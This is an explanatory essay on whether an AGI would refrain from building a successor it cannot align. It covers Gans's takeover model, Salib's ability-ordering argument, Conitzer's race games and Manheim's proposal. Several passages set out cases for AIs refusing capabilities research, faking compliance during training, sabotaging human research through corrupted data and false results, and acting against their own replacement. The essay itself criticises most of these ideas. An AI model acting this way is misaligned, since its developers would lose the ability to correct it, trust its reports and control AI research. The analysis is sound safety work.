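An AGI with lasting goals would put them at risk by building a successor that didn't share them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) presents an economic model in which this risk stops an AI that cares only about paper clips from taking over the world. Gans first proposed the idea in Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), where he called it preliminary and nowhere near peer review.

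### A paper-clip maker that stays weak

The model describes a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything that weaker people own. The AI starts with no strength and no resources. Besides making clips, it can invest in research, which lets it make clips from more kinds of material, or in power, which lets it take material from others.

Suppose ten people, each stronger than the last, own 10 tonnes of steel each, and the AI must use 4 tonnes to become stronger than the next person. Each step leaves it with 6 more tonnes, so it continues until it has taken all 100 tonnes, of which 60 are left for clips. It needs some way to get the steel for the first step, such as persuasion or trade. Gans proves more generally that the AI takes everything if, at every level of strength, the next person has more resources than the AI needs to overpower that person.

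He then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Whoever switches on an AI has a control problem if:

1. the new AI has different interests;
2. it wants more resources than its maker, and everyone no stronger than its maker, own between them;
3. it is more powerful than its maker.

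The power-seeking AI meets all three conditions. It would use everything it took to become more powerful, and the clip maker would be too weak to stop it and would end up with no steel. If the clip maker can buy even 5 tonnes of steel by honest trade, it does better by leaving the power-seeking AI switched off. It will still switch on research AIs, because they can't take anything from it and have the same reason not to switch on a power-seeking AI.

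Gans concludes that the clip-making AI will get its resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence can't make people worse off. The second claim is too strong. If the AI outbids a carmaker for steel, the carmaker is worse off even though the trade was voluntary.

Salib thinks both of Gans's main assumptions are open to dispute. One is that self-improvement means creating specialised, power-seeking systems. Human developers mostly improve AI by training more capable general models or giving a model better tools, and an AI could do the same. Gans admits that if a single AI could gain power while keeping its original goal, it would take everything after all.

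The second is that the AI can't solve the alignment problem. The clip maker might, for example, give the power-seeking AI the goal of collecting steel and handing it over. Gans replies that the power-seeking AI could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep gathering power and would resist being switched off. But that problem comes from one badly chosen goal. If the clip maker could give the other AI its own goal of making clips, the two would have no reason to fight over the steel. Specialisation is therefore dangerous to the clip maker only if it can't align the specialist.

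### How sure would the AI have to be?

In Gans's model, the power-seeking AI has no chance of serving the clip maker's goal. A real AI would have to weigh some chance of success against some chance of failure.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 0.3 of its goal unaided, 0.9 through a faithful successor, and nothing through an unfaithful one. If the chance that the successor is faithful is *q*, building it achieves 0.9*q* of the goal on average. The AI should build it if 0.9*q* is more than 0.3, or *q* is more than one third. If a rival would cut the AI's unaided share to 0.1, *q* would only need to be more than one ninth.

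Let *U* be the value the AI expects without a successor, *F* the value it expects with a faithful successor, and *N* the value it expects with an unfaithful one. If *q* is the probability that the successor is faithful, the AI should build it when *q* is greater than (*U* − *N*)/(*F* − *N*).

| Situation | Unaided | Faithful successor | Unfaithful successor | Chance of fidelity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
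| No rival | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 33% |
| A rival takes most of the resources | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 11% |
| An unfaithful successor still does some good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14% |
| The AI has nearly achieved its goal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 89% |
| The AI can achieve almost nothing unaided | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1% |

The last two rows show how much the decision depends on the AI's ambitions. An accounting AI whose only goal is to balance one firm's books can already do most of that, so it has little reason to gamble on a successor. An AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible could make astronomically more with a superintelligence's help, so it might accept even a tiny chance of success. Gans's clip maker is therefore the kind of AI that would be least cautious if its successor had any chance of keeping its goal.

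An AI might also do better by waiting. Suppose the chance of fidelity is 50% now, and a year of alignment research would raise it to 90%. Building now is worth 0.45, and building next year is worth 0.81, ignoring any loss from the delay. So the AI should wait, even though 50% is well above one third. But if a rival might build first and leave the AI with only 0.1, waiting is worth less, and its advantage disappears when the chance of losing the race reaches 51%.

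### Which ability comes first?

An AI can choose not to build a successor only if it knows it has that choice. Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. The last column gives his estimate of the danger to people.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
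|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Works on alignment first, then has to learn how to improve itself | Low |
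| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because AIs usually acquire easy abilities before hard ones. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways. Knowing this is nearly enough to see the risk, but improving itself also requires expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are rare among capable ones. An AI looking for a way to build a capable system would probably find many ways to build misaligned ones before it found a way to build an aligned one.

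Watching a *Terminator* film is enough to understand the risk of building an AI that can't be controlled, but few people can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Similarly, GPT-4 could already explain the risk in May 2023, when Salib wrote the first version of his paper, although it didn't seem to be very good at machine-learning research.

An AI that can explain a risk might still not act on it. An AI could also contribute to its own improvement without understanding much about it. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib suggested that models like GPT-4 might help produce their successors just by writing text for them to train on. His paper excludes such cases because it counts only deliberate self-improvement, but they could still lead to a powerful system that nobody had checked.

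Salib's danger ratings are also inconsistent. The sequence "see the risk, align, improve" is rated low danger, and "align, see the risk, improve" is rated high. In both, the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it has no reason to hold back.

His second argument is that the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that was safe for other reasons. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people should solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment came before any awareness of the risk, it would have to happen without anyone trying, perhaps because every sufficiently intelligent system discovers the same moral truths. He makes an exception for the first order in the table, which he rates as moderately or highly dangerous if it turned out to be likely.

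The first step assumes that people and AIs face the same alignment problem. But if preserving existing goals is much easier than conveying goals to a machine, an AI could solve its problem before people solved theirs. It would then improve itself without pausing, and nothing in that situation would keep people safe.

### The missing plateau

Salib predicts that AI progress will level off, "at least if the AIs have any say," once AI can do every cognitive task about as well as an average person. An AI at that level should understand the risk of building a successor but be unable to align one, so it would prefer to stop.

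Progress had not levelled off by late 2026, and AI was doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic. But people decide what that research is for and when to train a new model, so the AIs have hardly any say. The prediction has therefore not been properly tested. For the same reason, it is of little use in forecasting what will happen while companies remain in charge.

A better test would be whether an AI that willingly does other programming work holds back when asked to build something more capable than itself. The AI that Conitzer asked to train a language model readily went on to improve it, but that model was far too weak to threaten anything. Claude Sonnet 5's work on training a slightly more capable Claude model is a closer case, but the purpose was to make the other model better aligned. Neither result shows what a system with lasting goals would do.

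### Reasons to build it anyway

The simplest reason an AGI might build a successor it could not control is that someone orders it to. Salib said in the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that can help with advanced AI research. Conitzer lists four newer companies pursuing recursive self-improvement: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. An AI that has learned to follow instructions may simply do the work. It may not know what the work is for, because a large project consists of thousands of small tasks. An agent that fixes a bug in data-processing code may not know that the data will train its successor.

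Second, it might misjudge the risk. Suppose it needs at least a one-third chance that its successor will be faithful to its goal. If it believes the chance is 50% when the true chance is 10%, it will go ahead. It expects to achieve 0.45 of its goal, but the true average is 0.09, less than the 0.3 it would have achieved by doing nothing. This can happen even if AIs judge the risk well on average. Suppose the true chance is 20% and ten AIs each make their own estimate. If nine put it below one third and one puts it at 40%, only the most overoptimistic AI builds a successor.

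Training could make such mistakes more common, even if no one intends it to. Developers reward an AI researcher for making progress, and a system that believes its alignment methods are good enough will make more progress than one that often stops because it doubts them.

Even an AI with lasting goals might care little about its successor's goals. It might value technical progress for its own sake, or expect a more intelligent system to have better values than its own. Salib's argument doesn't apply to such an AI, because a successor wouldn't threaten anything the AI cares about.

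### When a rival might build first

Even an AI or company that understands the risk and cares about it may choose differently if it has a rival. Conitzer models two parties, such as companies or countries, that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it, but each process that starts does expected damage *r* to *both* parties.

Suppose *r* is 0.75 and the damage from two processes adds up. If the other party holds back, starting is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and holding back is worth 0. If the other party starts, starting too is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and holding back is worth −0.75. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each party does 0.25 better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each gets −0.5 instead of the 0 each would get if both held back.

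But a second process may add less damage than the first, or none. It adds none if any such process would destroy humanity by itself, or if no such process would. Conitzer works out the case where the second process adds as much damage as the first and the case where it adds none, and thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle column below applies the same method to a case where it adds half as much. The figures show what each party gets if both start.

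| Damage from one process | Damage adds up | Second process does half the damage | Second process does no further damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start: +0.5 | Both start: +0.625 | Both start: +0.75 |
| 0.75 | Both start: −0.5 | Both start: −0.125 | Both start: +0.25 |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Either both start (−1.25) or neither does | Either both start (−0.5) or neither does |

The two cells with two possible outcomes are *stag hunts*, in which a party's best choice depends on what the other does. Starting would be foolish if the other party holds back, but once the other has started, most of the damage will happen anyway, so a party does better to start too and get the benefits.

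Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is going to light candles, the other gains nothing by refraining, because the whole house will burn down either way. It would still be odd for sensible people to both light candles in such a house, but he suggests it could happen through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then only big ones were on sale. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods. He thinks the parties should be able to agree on the safer outcome. A stag hunt is easier to settle by agreement than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

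Nobody knows how large *r* is. Conitzer's working group, which met in October 2026 at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a more powerful version of today's software, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

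### Could AIs agree to hold back?

The two parties could also be AIs, in which case *r* would stand for the damage to each AI's goals. Salib thinks AIs might escape a race more easily than people can, for three reasons.

First, the AIs could show each other their code. An AI could adopt the rule "hold back if the other AI has this same rule, and otherwise build". If two AIs with this rule read each other's code, both hold back. Neither gains by changing its code to build, because the other would see the change and build too. With Conitzer's figures for the prisoner's dilemma, that would lower the result from 0 to −0.5. People can't make promises this way because they can't read each other's intentions.

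Second, some of them might be exact copies. If two copies in the same situation always make the same decision, one won't build while the other holds back. Each therefore only has to compare both building with both holding back, and in the prisoner's dilemma both holding back is better.

Third, there might be very few AGIs. Several dozen laboratories may be capable of advancing AI, but the first AI able to improve itself would have no peers to negotiate with.

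The first method requires AIs to understand each other's code, which Salib acknowledges may be very hard. Two neural networks could check that they were identical, but if they differed, as those from rival companies would, neither could easily tell what the other would do. Even agents from one developer may choose differently if they have seen different things. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in. Being the only AI that can improve itself helps only until people build a second.

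### Should AIs refuse to do the research?

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim proposed that AI systems should refuse to help develop more capable AI unless the work is purely for safety. He wrote partly for future AIs, whose training data might include his argument. He argued that an AI that does this research is creating its replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard the old model once the new one is ready. Companies will also try to shape each new model's goals to suit themselves, he argued, so the old model can't expect the new one to share its values. He added that an uncontrolled race could be bad for AIs in general, even those that care nothing about people.

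Manheim himself recognised the main weakness, which is that a company can punish refusals or keep retraining a model until it complies. One reply was that this may not work reliably, because a model that recognises when it is being trained could learn to comply only during training. That may protect its refusals, but it would also make it harder for developers to correct anything else about the model.

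Another objection was that the AIs would face the same pressures as people, because each could reason that if it refused, a rival company's AI would do the work anyway. A counterargument was that many people keep going because they are unsure that the danger is real, and more capable AIs should be less unsure. That is plausible, but both parties in the prisoner's dilemma above still start even though they know exactly how great the danger is.

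A third objection was that an AI only slightly more intelligent than people might solve alignment, and would then have no reason to refuse to build a successor. Someone answered that if the AI worked on alignment instead of its assigned capabilities research, Manheim's proposal would have succeeded. That would change what the AI worked on, but whether people benefited would depend on whose goals the solution served.

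In one role-playing exercise about the future of AI, according to a participant, the misaligned AIs refused to make themselves superintelligent because they doubted that they could control the result. Since people were imagining what the AIs would do, this shows that the argument can persuade people, but not that it would persuade an AI.

An AI can refuse openly and still be corrigible in the sense used here, if it lets its developers retrain it or switch it off. It isn't corrigible if it pretends to cooperate but does the work badly, because its developers can't correct behaviour it hides from them.

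### Would people be any safer?

If a roughly human-level AI held off building a successor until it could align one, people would at least have that time to solve their own alignment problem. Salib describes this as a race in which people have "a fighting chance", though he conceded in the interview that an AI only slightly more intelligent than people might solve the problem faster.

An AI that didn't share its developers' goals would hold back only until it was sure it could build a superintelligence that would reliably pursue the AI's own goals. People might then be no better off than if it had built a successor at once, unless they had used the delay to find and fix the misalignment.

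A cautious AI could also be dangerous in other ways. Salib warns that AI could cause harm comparable to nuclear war or a pandemic without being superintelligent, and the AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 had not redesigned themselves first. Gans's model excludes such dangers by assuming that an AI can't gain power without creating a specialist. Nothing in the model prevents a person from switching on a power-seeking AI directly.

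An AI that fears more capable AI might even sabotage its makers' research. Salib suggests that AIs which had agreed not to improve themselves could also stop people from improving AI, by corrupting data, adding faults to code, damaging hardware or producing false results. They would have another motive, because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. But people would no longer control AI research, and the AIs would have the same motive to sabotage work on a safer replacement.

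Restraint also has to be nearly universal. If 20 AIs could each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they are copies of one system, their decisions won't be independent and the chance could be as high as 90%, but a single flaw in that system's judgement could then affect all 20.

An AI could avoid the danger of sabotage by telling its developers that it couldn't vouch for its successor and leaving the decision to them. The warning could be useful, because the AI might know more than anyone else about how the successor worked. But the developers would have to decide whether the AI was sincere or just trying not to be replaced, and a competitor with a less candid AI might not receive a warning.
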